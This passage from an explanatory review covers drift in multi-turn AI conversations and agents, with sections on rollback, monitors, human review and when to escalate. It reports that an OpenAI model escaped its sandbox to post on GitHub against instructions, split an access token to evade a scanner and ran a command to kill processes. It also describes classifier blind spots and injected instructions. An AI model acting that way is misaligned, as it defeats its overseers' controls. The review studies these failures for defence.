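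Keeping only the most recent turns in the context worked better. Gemma 3 12B stayed accurate for longer, and the fewer turns the software kept, the better the model did. This suits a running total, because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns. A model working as a tutor could lose track of what the student has learned, because its latest reply doesn't contain all of it.

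To see whether self-conditioning occurs outside this artificial task, the researchers read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They estimated that in 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures, respectively, agents similarly repeated a mistake until the run could not recover. These estimates are rough, since it is often unclear which step in such a run was wrong.

### Conversations that settle into a pattern

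Deleting old replies may not be enough to stop drift, because some patterns may come from the model itself. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. In one condition, two copies of the same model took opposite sides. The researchers computed an embedding for each reply and subtracted the average for its topic, to leave mainly differences in style and approach.

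The debates started close together in this space, then each model's debates moved towards their own region. Selected debates ended in similar regions when repeated, and the models' debates still separated when both copies had a neutral role. Ko and Geiping call these regions *attractors*, a term for states that a changing system tends to settle into.

The paper's main score for how separate the regions are is much weaker evidence. For models A and B, it divides the average squared distance between their final replies by the spread of A's own replies, $W_A$, where B is the model closest to A. All the models scored between 1.50 and 4.08, and the paper treats any value above 1 as a sign of separation. But if $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the centres of the two sets,

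$$S = \frac{\lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2 + W_A + W_B}{W_A} = 1 + \frac{W_B}{W_A} + \frac{\lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2}{W_A}.$$

This score is above 1 for any two sets of replies that vary at all. Two sets with the same centre and the same spread would score 2, even though they overlap completely. The plotted paths and the repeated runs are better evidence for the attractors.

The experiment did not test whether a settled debate could be pushed out of its region. The closest evidence comes from pairing different models, which tended to move towards each other's regions, but not equally. Claude Haiku pulled its partners strongly, and they took up its habit of commenting on the conversation itself. GPT-4.1 nano was easy to pull. Because the partners were there from the first turn, these results show that incoming messages influence where a conversation ends up, but not whether they can move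 one that has already settled. Researchers could test that by swapping in a new partner at turn 15.

Attractors would also limit how much a restart can help. A new conversation removes the tutor's four bad replies but keeps the same model and student. If she pleads as she did before, the tutor may well be solving exercises for her again by the eighth one.

### Can a correction strengthen the drift?

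Yao (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction*, is more pessimistic, claiming that a user's objections can strengthen the pattern. In the paper's hypothetical example, an exhausted employee has to finish a report by morning but tells an assistant several times that they don't want to write it tonight. Each time, the assistant sympathises and then suggests an easier way to write it. Finally it points out that "you're still here, talking with me, arguing with me", as though this showed a wish to continue. The employee gives in and supplies the details, the assistant writes the report, and the employee shares with the assistant the joy of finishing.

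According to Yao, every reply contains a guess about what the user wants, which stays in the context and influences the next guess. Early on, the user's corrections improve the guesses. In what the paper calls the *critical regime*, the model interprets each new message through its old guesses, so it takes a refusal as a request for a better plan and as further evidence for the old guess. The paper also claims that drift can slow down but never reverse while the conversation continues and nobody clears the context, and that the only way to stop it is to leave the conversation.

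Yao supports this claim with an imagined scene and informal observation, and states that no controlled experiment has tested the framework. Yao also cites a mathematical model by Chandra and colleagues in which even a perfectly rational user can form false beliefs by talking to a flattering chatbot. That result is about the user's beliefs, so it doesn't show that corrections backfire.

The claim that corrections fail in the critical regime is also circular, because a conversation is judged to have reached that regime when corrections fail. The broader claim, that drift can't reverse, conflicts with experiments described earlier. In *ContextEcho*, a single scripted exchange made Claude models return to an assistant's manner, and even overshoot it, with the whole coding session still in the context. Restating a rule also kept Gemma2 27B mostly compliant in Robinette and colleagues' longest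 conversations. Those tests measured output format and how models describe themselves, and a model that has misjudged what its user wants may be harder to correct.

Corrections can make a model perform worse, as the longest one did with Gemma 7B, but exposure to forbidden words is a simpler explanation for that than Yao's framework. To test the framework, researchers could add a correction to one copy of a drifted conversation and a neutral message of the same length to another, then compare the replies ten turns later. If objections reinforce the pattern, the replies in the corrected copy should be further from what the user asked for.

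### Four ways to treat the old answers

An operator who finds the tutor solving exercises can correct it and continue, delete the bad replies, replace the conversation with a summary, or start a new conversation.

| Remedy | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in place | The whole conversation, including the bad replies | Nothing |
| Delete the drifted replies | The student's messages and the tutor's good replies | Anything useful in the deleted replies |
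| Summarise and continue | Whatever the summary includes | Exact wording, and possibly the rule |
| Start afresh | The system prompt | The student's progress and everything else she has written |

Correcting a model in place, with its drifted answers still in the context, is the easiest option and does the least damage if the alarm was false. It also leaves the model with the most to overcome. In Laban and Hayashi's experiment, even a complete restatement of the task recovered only about half of the lost performance.

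#### Deleting the model's replies

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) expresses the case for deletion as an inequality. If $U_t$ is everything the user has written by turn *t* and $A_{t-1}$ is everything the assistant has replied, then on average

$$P(\text{correct} \mid U_t, A_{t-1}) < P(\text{correct} \mid U_t).$$

The model would do better without its earlier replies in the context, because each one reflects how the model understood the task at the time, and that understanding may be out of date. The paper cites Huang and colleagues (2026), who found that omitting these replies recovered much of the accuracy lost in conversation.

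The inequality describes tasks that the user reveals bit by bit, and it probably doesn't hold for conversations in general. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 label 150 conversations from WildChat, a collection of chats with real users, and the labels showed harmful influence from earlier replies in about 14% of turns. In one case, a user introduced a new place into a story and the model confused it with an earlier one. In the other 86%, deleting the replies would have removed no such harm, and it could have left the model without context it needed when the user referred back to one of them. For example, if a student asks why the tutor subtracted 7, the model needs the reply that contains that step.

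Deleting only the drifted replies avoids some of this, because the tutor's first four replies stay in the context as examples of following the rule. But someone has to decide which replies have drifted, and the fifth, in which the tutor did the subtraction and left the division, could be classified either way. Deletion also leaves the student's request for an answer without a reply, so the software would have to delete her message as well or write a better reply in the tutor's place.

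#### Summaries and fresh starts

Laban and Hayashi advise users of a lost model to ask it, "Please consolidate everything I've told you so far," and take the result to a new conversation. They support this with the high scores for putting all the pieces of the instruction into one message. But they prepared that message from the original instruction, while the user's summary comes from the lost model and may list the model's guesses among the user's requirements.

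Even an accurate summary of the tutor's session could prolong the drift. "When the student asks for the answer, the tutor shows her the working" accurately describes exercises eight to ten, but the next model to read it could take it as an instruction. The summary could also leave out the rule against giving answers, since the tutor had stopped applying it.

Neither Laban and Hayashi nor Handa and Azad compared summaries that kept the original instructions with summaries that dropped them. Sinha and colleagues' experiment with shortened contexts hints that keeping the instructions matters, because the model could discard old turns but still needed the dictionary from the opening message to look up each number. The school could likewise copy the system prompt word for word and summarise only what the student has written and done. A model that hasn't taken part in the conversation could write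 the summary, but it would still read the drifted replies unless the software removed them first.

Starting a new conversation has the strongest evidence behind it, at least for tasks that fit into one complete message. But it repairs less than it seems to. If the tutor saved a note that this student prefers full solutions, it may retrieve that note in the new conversation, and any false entries in the gradebook will still be there.

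The main drawback of starting a new conversation is losing the student's progress, but less is lost when the work divides into separate parts. The school could open a new conversation for each exercise, with the original rule and two lines on what the student can already do. She could still gradually get the tutor to break the rule during one long exercise, but the context would no longer contain its replies to earlier exercises for it to copy.

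## When should the system undo its steps or call a human?

Clearing or rewriting a conversation changes only what the model reads. Suppose the school's agent is allowed to order workbooks, and it pays a supplier £40 when it was asked only to find out a price. A rollback removes the message that records the payment, but the supplier keeps the money. The agent may then pay again, because it has no record of the first payment.

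*Revisable by Design* (2026) divides an agent's situation into two parts. The *epistemic state* is the context and the information in it, which software can always cut back to an earlier point. The *world state* is whatever the agent has changed outside the conversation. How much of that anyone can restore depends on the action. Looking up a price changes nothing. An agent can reverse a file rename, but it can't take back an email that a parent has read.

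OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an incident in which an internal model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions were to submit entries on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its *sandbox*, the closed environment meant to contain it, and submitted its method to GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cited it.

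### Reads, writes and lasting causes

El Hamraoui and colleagues classify drift by what the agent did after the drift began and by whether the cause is still present. A *read* looks something up and leaves it unchanged, while a *write* creates, sends, pays or deletes something. The cases below are invented.

| Type of drift | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Transient read drift | While marking homework, the tutor starts browsing the chemistry timetable for no lasting reason | Roll back and try again |
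| Persistent read drift | A shared worksheet tells tutors to open the answer key first, and the tutor does | Roll back and add a warning about the worksheet |
| Write drift | The tutor solves exercise eight itself, records it as the student's work and emails her parents about it | Undo the reversible writes and roll back, or call a human if any write is irreversible |

After a rollback in the timetable case, the tutor will probably mark the homework, since nothing is there to mislead it again. In the worksheet case, it would read the same line again, so the software has to add a note about what went wrong. The pleading student is also a persistent cause, since a rollback doesn't stop her from asking again.

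In the write-drift case, someone has to delete the false gradebook entry before the tutor can safely restart, and nobody can take back the email. El Hamraoui and colleagues call a write *irreversible* if the agent has no operation that restores the earlier state using only the information it has at the time of recovery. By this definition, a change can be irreversible even in a program that allows editing. If the tutor overwrites a mark and nothing records the old one, the tutor can still edit the gradebook but lacks the information to restore the old mark.

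Whether a write is reversible can therefore depend on what the software saved beforehand. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, similarly argues that a system can repair the damage from a stored fact that turns out to be false only if it recorded which decisions and side effects the fact led to. The survey found this ability rare, and the ability to undo outside effects such as payments rarer still.

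### Walking backwards through a run

The recovery module that El Hamraoui and colleagues built sits outside the agent. A separate detector gives it a suspected onset, and it works backwards from there. One small language model does five jobs, with a different prompt for each:

1. Decide whether the step fits the task.
2. If it doesn't, list the writes that succeeded and any reads unrelated to the task.
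3. Name the applications involved, so that software can fetch their documentation.
4. Use the documentation to sort the writes into reversible and irreversible ones.
5. After a set number of aligned steps in a row, choose between a rollback and a human.

Suppose the detector suspects step 9 of the homework run, and two aligned steps in a row end the search.

| Step | What the tutor did | Verdict | Writes |
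|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Emailed the parents that she had solved exercise eight | Drifted | Email, irreversible |
| 8 | Recorded exercise eight as her own work | Drifted | Gradebook entry, reversible |
| 7 | Opened the answer key | Drifted | None |
| 6 | Opened her attempt at exercise eight | Aligned | – |
| 5 | Read her answer to exercise seven | Aligned | – |

This case goes to a human because of the email. If the tutor had only opened the answer key, the module would have rolled the messages back to step 6.

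The published procedure searches only backwards from the suspected onset, so if the detector correctly named step 7, the module would miss the later email and gradebook entry. It would find no writes and roll back the messages without alerting anyone. This is harmless if the detector stops the agent at the suspected step, but otherwise the search should start from the last step the agent took.

Stopping after a few aligned steps is also risky. A drifted agent may return to its task for a while, but the method assumes that it doesn't. If the tutor had also opened the answer key at step 3, the search would have ended before reaching that step, and the rollback would have left the mistake in the context.

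El Hamraoui and colleagues also give two different rules for the final decision. According to the main text, any write during the drift goes to a human. The prompt for the final decision sends a case to a human only if a write is irreversible or unrelated to the task, and it recommends a rollback only if there were no drifted writes. Neither of the prompt's instructions covers a false gradebook entry that is related to the task and easy to delete. A rollback would leave the entry in place because the module can't delete it, and El Hamraoui and colleagues leave that ability to later work.

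### Forty tasks in simulated apps

The module's main test used AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent completes errands through about 450 functions of nine simulated apps, including Gmail and the payment service Venmo. El Hamraoui and colleagues caused drift by inserting a malicious instruction to carry out a different task into the agent's messages. The test covered only read drift. For the persistent kind, the instruction stayed somewhere such as the mailbox, where the agent would find it again after the rollback.

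They trained Granite 3.3 2B, a model with two billion parameters, to do the five jobs and compared it with a much larger model doing the same jobs. The larger model was whichever one the agent ran on, either GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini. The table gives the number of tasks completed out of 40.

| Agent and type of drift | No drift | Drift, no recovery | Trained small model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
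| GPT-4o, transient | About 14 (35.3%) | 0 | 11 (27.5%) | 13 (32.5%) |
| GPT-4o, persistent | 17 (42.5%) | 0 | 14 (35.0%) | 18 (45.0%) |
| GPT-4o-mini, persistent | 8 (20.0%) | 0 | 3 (7.5%) | 5 (12.5%) |

With GPT-4o as the agent, the small model restored about four-fifths of the tasks the agent could complete without drift. The remaining gap was about three tasks for both types of drift. GPT-4o's score without drift also differed by about three tasks between the two experiments, so a gap of that size could be due to chance. GPT-4o-mini recovered less because it often failed to use the warning after the rollback, especially on harder tasks.

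Without training, the small model rescued none of the tasks with transient drift. Training partly taught it to write its answers in a form the software could read. The training reward combined eight checks of format and length with one content score from a judge model.

These results provide little evidence of how well the module finds where drift began, because the experiment supplied the suspected onset. If that step was accurate, a very short program could have removed the malicious instruction by deleting everything from that step on, without any diagnosis. El Hamraoui and colleagues did not test such a program. The onset of gradual drift like the tutor's is also harder to locate than the sudden change produced by an inserted instruction.

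The test didn't measure the value of calling a human either. It included no drift with writes, and a task in which the module wrongly called a human was "not counted". Such tasks were probably counted as failures rather than dropped, because the overall scores with recovery all correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 40. The paper doesn't report how often they occurred.

The only evidence for the reversibility decision is the judge model's ratings of 20 sample prompts, which rose from 0.72 to 0.78 out of 1 with training, the smallest improvement among the four jobs that had room for one. El Hamraoui and colleagues warn that the module could invent a way to undo a write and that the judge might not notice. That would be the most harmful mistake in the procedure, because the module would treat permanent damage as repairable.

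### Restoring the files along with the messages

If the agent works inside a computer that the operator controls, the operator can save the whole environment and restore it later. *AgentRewind* (2026) saves the agent's context and the state of its environment, and returns both to the same point. It also keeps a memory of earlier attempts, so the agent can learn from its mistakes without repeating them. Older tools can save and restore running programs, and DeltaBox extends them to the files in an agent's sandbox, but these tools don't manage the agent's recovery.

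The retained memory can become false. Suppose the tutor notes that it has entered exercise eight in the gradebook, and the software then restores the gradebook to its earlier state. The note describes an entry that no longer exists, and the tutor may skip an exercise that still needs marking. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) criticises *AgentRewind* for not modelling which retained information is still valid, and for relying mainly on the agent to start its own recovery. A drifted agent may not recognise that it needs to recover.

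Notes such as "the worksheet's advice is wrong" remain true after a restoration, since they describe the cause of the error rather than the state of the gradebook. The software could keep those notes and discard claims about what the agent has already changed. But it can only restore what it has saved. The school can take a snapshot of its gradebook every minute, but it can't do the same for the parents' inbox or the supplier's bank account, which belong to other people.

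### Escalation in products

One simple safeguard is to limit the length of a conversation. In February 2023, Microsoft limited its Bing chatbot to 50 turns (a question and its reply) per day and 5 per session, after which users had to start a new session. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* explains that very long sessions could confuse the model and that most users found their answers within 5 turns. Digital Trends (2023) reported that the limits had risen to 10 turns per session and 120 per day by 8 March.

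If a program ends every conversation after five rounds, users can't persuade it to continue, and it needs no drift detector. But it ends good conversations too, and a maths lesson can easily take more than five rounds. The limit also can't stop an agent from making a payment in its first reply.

#### Blocking an action before calling anyone

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier checks potentially risky actions before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a quick filter flags suspicious actions, and a slower check reasons about only those before deciding whether to block them. A block also acts as a reminder, because the agent receives the reason for it and an instruction to find a safer way to proceed instead of working around it.

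After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the software stops the agent and hands control to the user. If no user is present, it ends the run. The full check blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions in a sample of 10,000. At that rate, a session would need about 5,000 harmless actions to reach twenty blocks through false alarms alone. Three false alarms in a row are more likely than they would be if each block were independent, because a blocked agent may try something similar and be blocked again for the same reason.

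The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the text its tools return. This prevents an agent's claim that a deletion is safe, or instructions on a malicious web page, from directly influencing the classifier. Anthropic also found that adding the explanations and tool results made its classifier worse at spotting actions that went beyond what the user wanted. El Hamraoui and colleagues require a recovery module to resist the original drift, but their module reads the content of each drifted step, which could include the malicious instruction that caused the drift.

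The classifier still missed 17% of 52 such actions from real sessions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some code hasn't necessarily agreed to have its history erased.

#### Suspending the model

OpenAI withdrew the model in the GitHub case from internal use, partly because checking actions one at a time had failed. In another incident, a scanner blocked the model from using an access token, a kind of password. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running. Each step looked harmless to the scanner, though the model's comments described the plan.

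Before restoring limited access, OpenAI trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs and added a monitor that reads the whole run. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and decides whether to continue. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier incidents. It reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, though it gives no numbers, and that the actions they missed were of low severity.

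In one miss, the model ran a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on that machine. The command timed out before it took effect, so the severity of the miss seems to have depended on luck. The decision about when to intervene should depend more on what an action could have done than on its actual outcome.

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a longer chain of safeguards that OpenAI uses when training and testing its most capable models. Detectors that read the model's activations pass suspicious activity to more powerful automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, the system pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power an activity uses.

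If the reviewers don't respond, the system therefore pauses the agent, which is a safer default than letting it continue. But an agent could still run for an hour after the monitoring system flags a concern, because OpenAI aims to issue the alert within 30 minutes and the reviewers then have another 30 minutes to respond. The model in the GitHub case took about that long to escape its sandbox. Pausing the agent before consulting the reviewers avoids this delay but stops more harmless runs.

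Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, propose a supervisor that ends a run when the agent's actions contradict its stated intentions, for instance when the agent refuses a request and then starts carrying it out. In tests that replayed recorded failures, the supervisor intercepted the violations without stopping any harmless runs, but they had designed it after studying those same failures.

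### What human reviewers catch

Calling a human prevents harm only if the human notices the problem. In an experiment reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers did coding work and approved or rejected the agent's commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one command awaiting approval with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

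Reviewers also got worse over time. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate didn't change.

Anthropic ran this study to support a change to its own product. The testers worked in a practice environment where mistakes had no real consequences, and people reviewing code they own may be more careful. But real users of Claude Code also approve 97% of requests. Most commands are harmless, so this doesn't prove that users approve them without reading. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work, so they evidently read some requests with care. A plan may give people more to disagree with, or may be easier to understand than a line of code.

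Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose the mode themselves, and people doing riskier work may have preferred to approve each action.

#### Too many requests

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of coding agents mishandling files and found that problems with human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking permission, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. In 31, users couldn't tell from the request what the action would do. For example, a request to run a file called `setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

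*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) attributes part of the problem to the user's workload. The user has to pursue their own goal while checking the agent's accuracy, judging whether each step is safe and predicting its consequences. Agents usually ask for input at points set by their own processing, regardless of what the user is doing. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that, long before anything visibly goes wrong, reviewers can come to trust the system too much and eventually lose the skills they need to check it.

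People disagree about what is dangerous, so more attention wouldn't settle every case. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not. Their agreement was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A system that learns from one reviewer's decisions may therefore call another reviewer too often or too rarely.

Monitoring many runs need not produce many alerts. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents checked tens of millions of runs in five months and sent about 1,000 to human reviewers, or about seven a day. Many of these came from staff deliberately provoking the agents. The monitor flagged every incident that employees had reported separately, but both could have missed other incidents.

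Even a correct alert can fail if nobody has to act on it. A monitoring tool warned OpenAI about its agents on 27 June 2026, weeks before they broke into the AI company Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

#### What to put in the report

The module built by El Hamraoui and colleagues writes a short report for the human that covers the goal, the step where drift began, the effects on the environment, the risk, the writes and a recommendation. For the homework run, it might read: "The tutor was asked to mark homework. From step 7, it used the answer key. It recorded exercise eight as the student's work and emailed her parents that she had solved it. The entry can be deleted, but the email can't be recalled. The recommendation is to delete the entry and write to the parents."

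A teacher can act on the summary without reading the transcript. The summary describes effects instead of commands, which addresses the complaint about `setup.py`. But a small model wrote it, and a teacher who reads only the summary may also accept its mistakes.

There is little evidence that better reports lead to better decisions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies of people checking the work of an agent that operates a computer. With the usual long list of steps and summaries, participants missed small errors that had large effects. With a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final answers were not meaningfully more accurate, so their confidence was a poor measure of whether the display improved their decisions.

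### A rule for interrupting

When a monitor flags an action before it runs, the system can allow it, ask a human or block it. Let $p$ be the chance that the action is harmful and $H$ the cost of the harm, including the cost of undoing whatever is reversible. A question to the teacher costs $C$, and she stops a harmful action with probability $r$. Blocking a legitimate action costs $B$, because someone has to do it by hand. The expected costs are

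$$\text{allow} = pH, \qquad \text{ask} = C + p(1-r)H, \qquad \text{block} = (1-p)B.$$

Asking the teacher is better than allowing the action when $prH > C$. The formula assumes that the teacher never rejects a legitimate action and that the agent waits for her answer.

This example uses $p = 0.25$, close to the one correct alarm in four calculated earlier, with $C = 5$ and $B = 20$ minutes of staff time. The table compares an attentive teacher, who stops 80% of harmful actions, with one who stops 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did. The figures for harm are also in minutes of staff time and are invented.

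| Flagged action | Harm | Allow | Ask, attentive teacher | Ask, inattentive teacher | Block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradebook entry, old value saved | 2 | **0.5** | 5.1 | 5.4 | 15 |
| Email to the parents | 80 | 20 | **9** | 22.3 | 15 |
| Payment to an unknown account | 600 | 150 | 35 | 134.6 | **15** |

The gradebook entry isn't worth an interruption, so the system should allow it and keep a log. For the email, asking an attentive teacher is the best option, but asking an inattentive one is worse than allowing every flagged email. A mistaken payment would be so costly that the system should block the payment even if the teacher is attentive, and let the school's office pay the supplier if the payment is legitimate. Claude Code treats attempts to send private data elsewhere similarly. Its classifier never approves them, so a user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run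 the command personally.

The chance of harm matters as much as its size. In the example of the email and the attentive teacher, asking is better than allowing only when $p$, the chance of harm, is above 5/(0.8 × 80), or about 8%. If a monitor raises many false alarms, the chance that a flagged action is harmful could be lower than that.

The school can't set $r$ independently of its other choices, because each extra question may make the teacher less attentive. If questions about gradebook entries reduced her catch rate to 30%, the expected loss from asking about an email would be 5 + 0.25 × 0.7 × 80 = 19 minutes, which is barely better than allowing it and worse than blocking it.

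The school could also reduce the harm by holding every outgoing email for an hour. If the monitor detects the drift within that hour, the software can delete the email along with the messages that led to it. The time lost would then be close to the gradebook entry's 2 minutes instead of 80, and the system could usually roll back without calling the teacher. Most emails to parents can wait an hour, but the school would need to exempt urgent ones, such as a warning that a child has left school unexpectedly.
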